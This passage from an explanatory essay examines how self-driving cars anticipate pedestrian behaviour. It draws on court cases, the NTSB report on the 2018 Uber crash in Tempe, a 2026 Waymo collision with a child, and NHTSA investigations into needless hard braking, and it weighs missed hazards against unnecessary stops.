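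The German braking rule shows that regulators can set numbers. A fixed number is easy to check and applies to every company, but it suits a car braking in a lane better than a person on a pavement, who can do many more unexpected things. Official tests can also focus on what is easiest to specify. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests in the draft EU rules dealt mainly with other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

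Courts already decide, case by case, how likely an event must be before someone has to guard against it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside an English ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years. Britain's highest court held that the club could foresee such an accident but could lawfully ignore so small a risk. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), a blind man fell over a barrier that workmen had left across a pavement. About one Londoner in 500 was blind, and the same court held that the board should have allowed for blind pedestrians.

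Together, the two cases show that the law treats "foreseeable" and "likely enough to guard against" as separate questions, and that a small minority of pedestrians can be enough to require a precaution. They do not give a designer a threshold. Unlike a general rule, a court can examine what one person did and what the precaution would have cost, but only after someone is hurt.

The strongest case is for splitting the decision between a public body and engineers. The public body should set how often a car may meet behaviour it is unprepared for, because that rate affects how much risk is imposed on people who never agreed to it. Engineers are better placed to work out which speeds and turns the rate implies on a particular street, and an independent assessor could check their data. The UN's regulators have not yet adopted this division. GlobalAutoRegs lists the assessment of "competent and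 careful" driving on the agenda for their working group's meeting in The Hague, due to start on 7 December 2026.

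## Crashes and needless stops in deployed machines

After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes establish which human movements an automated car was prepared for. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did so for a death in Tempe, Arizona, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with an experimental driving system from Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and hit her at 39 mph. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

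### How the Uber car predicted the pedestrian's path

The car's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted a path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's movement so far. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the record of the object's movement and started again.

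| Time before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
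| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software never predicted that she would walk across the road, because it kept discarding the evidence that she was doing so. A robot in the room with two doors would have the same problem if it reset its belief to 0.5 after every step. After a person had walked 3 m towards the left-hand door, the robot's belief in that door would be 0.75 instead of nearly 0.90.

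### Threshold errors and other failures

Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers. This was a threshold error because the software excluded a common action from the allowed action set. The campus recordings that Certad and colleagues used contain 1,464 cases of people crossing away from a crosswalk.

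The software could still have predicted a crossing from a person's speed and direction if it had consistently labelled them as a pedestrian. Adding a crossing goal for all pedestrians would not have saved the woman in Tempe, because the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

The assumption about unidentified objects probably did more harm. Uber's software was least cautious about these objects, because it planned only for them to stay where they were. The confidence-aware planners that Fisac and colleagues tested instead allow for more movements when the model fits badly.

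Another threshold determined when the car could brake hard. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 m. It was still about 46 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m away. It then held off braking for one second to check the hazard or let the human operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car still did not brake hard, because its design ruled out full braking when that could only soften a collision, not prevent it.

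According to Tempe police, the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard as soon as it detected the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to act, it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39.

Other failures were unrelated to which human actions were likely. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's crossing, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator in the driver's seat spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

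Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

### A child between queuing cars

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. She got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The taxi, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

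Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

The comparison is with a human "in this same situation", which seems to include arriving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have passed a queue of cars outside a school more slowly, and driving slightly slower could have been enough to avoid hitting the girl. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can stop from 15.9 mph in the same distance. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but 15 mph on the stretch that ended about 40 feet (12 m) before. By Waymo's figures, a car doing 15 mph that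 braked equally hard at the same moment would have stopped before reaching her.

That does not make 15 mph a safe speed for passing every queue. Suppose a child might run out at 3 m/s from a gap 1 m to the side of the car's path. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s², it will stop before the child reaches its path only if it is travelling at 2.4 mph or less, a speed few people would accept for passing every line of stopped cars.

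NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. This concerns which actions the car should have allowed for before the girl appeared, whereas Waymo's comparison covers how well it reacted afterwards. The investigation appears to be still open, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary facts in March.

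The early accounts differed on a detail that affects how likely her action was. NHTSA's summary describes her running out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. Children often get out of cars queuing outside a school in the morning. Police said she crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). A designer could hardly treat that as too unlikely to consider outside a school.

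A person can also do something unexpected in full view. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell over in a San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo car approached. Her father said the car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Waymo said the car would not have hit her. The distance alone can't settle this, because 4 m is an ample margin if the car was already slowing gently but a very small one if it had just braked as hard as it could.

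### Cars that braked for no good reason

The freezing robot problem is harmless in a simulation, but a car that stops suddenly on a public road can be hit from behind. NHTSA has investigated needless braking at three companies. *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers Cruise, a driverless taxi company that has since closed, and *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which still have a human driver.

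| Company | Vehicles covered | What NHTSA counted | Collisions | Collisions with injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 |
| Zoox | 258 | No total published | 4 | 3 |
| Tesla | 695,000 | 25,900 vehicles with a reported incident | 0 | 0 |

For Cruise, this works out to one collision per 763 hard-braking events. NHTSA counted every event above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the car had good reason to brake, so the figure doesn't show how often the cars braked needlessly.

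About 3.7% of the Teslas had a reported incident. Drivers typically complained that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing in the lane ahead, often on sunny roads with shadows. This suggests the cars were misreading the road rather than overestimating what people might do. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, but an empty driverless taxi has no one to do this.

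The Zoox cases are closer to what happens when a threshold is too strict. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the cars could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. NHTSA had opened its investigation after two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). Braking in front of a fast motorcyclist makes a rear-end collision more likely. Wrong predictions about road users following close behind were also among the causes listed in Cruise's recall.

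Braking protects people in front of the robot, but it is a safe fallback only if the analysis also includes whoever is behind.

Cruise's cars also sometimes stopped and stayed where they were. None of the cases NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or injury, though the regulator noted that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops.

Rear-end collisions are a poor measure of excess caution, because some would happen at any likelihood threshold. In September 2026, for example, a car ran into the back of a Waymo taxi waiting at a red light in Atlanta, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

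Uber's record before Tempe shows how such counts can mislead. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed needless braking. The cars were unprepared for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, but a developer who relied on this record alone might have concluded that they braked too readily.

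### What a case can prove

One crash is enough to show that people take an action the car's software did not account for. It can also reveal a faulty step in the software, such as discarding the movement history, that crash totals would not show.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB report gives no count of the people who crossed in front of them away from a crosswalk. The death rate would be one in five if five people had done so and one in 5,000 if 5,000 had. Both rates are terrible, but a designer would look for very different faults in each case.

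According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, and five of these, or about one in 220, ended in a collision. In all five, the car tried to avoid the person. The rate depends on what Cruise classed as a conflict and leaves out pedestrians whom the cars passed without incident.

To choose a threshold, a designer has to weigh injuries from both errors. Counting only injuries, it is worth guarding against an additional action if:

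injuries prevented > extra hard stops × injuries per hard stop

Cruise had four collisions with injury in 7,632 hard-braking events, or roughly one for every 1,900 hard stops. At that rate, a rule that prevented one injury but caused 1,900 extra hard stops would cause about as many injuries as it prevented. With only four such collisions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 750 to 7,000 stops, and many of the recorded stops may have been necessary. The comparison also counts a bruise and a death equally. Case reports help estimate the last term in the formula, but not how many injuries a rule would prevent or how many extra stops it would cause.

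These figures come from cars. A delivery robot that can stop within a metre, with nobody driving close behind it, would cause far fewer injuries by stopping, so it could use a lower likelihood threshold.

Moving the threshold may not be the right remedy. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise in December 2022 for needless hard braking and another in October 2023 for too little caution around pedestrians. A car can brake needlessly for one person and fail to slow down for another. Changing a single threshold would reduce one problem but worsen the other, whereas better predictions could reduce both.

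Other faults would remain at any threshold. After hitting a person lying on the ground in its path, a Cruise car might try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a Zoox car that could stop detecting someone lying right beside it and then drive off.

### Why excess caution leaves fewer records

Official records mainly cover crashes, and most needless stops don't cause one. Even one of the four Zoox collisions did not meet the federal reporting criteria. Companies do, however, report very minor contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo calculates that the change in speed was below 1 mph in 43% of its reported collisions.

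It is also hard to tell whether a stop was needless, because that depends on what the person would have done if the car had kept going, which no sensor can record. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb while a car brakes may have been about to step out.

Harm caused by excess caution may be recorded under another cause. When a car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind, the crash may be attributed to the driver who hit it. If a stalled taxi delayed an ambulance, any harm to the patient would appear in hospital records, if anywhere.

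The number of complaints depends on publicity as well as on how often cars brake needlessly. Complaints to NHTSA about Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and the regulator noted that surges coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and news coverage. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla had updated the software in early 2022, so needless braking probably did become less common, but some drivers may have stopped reporting it.
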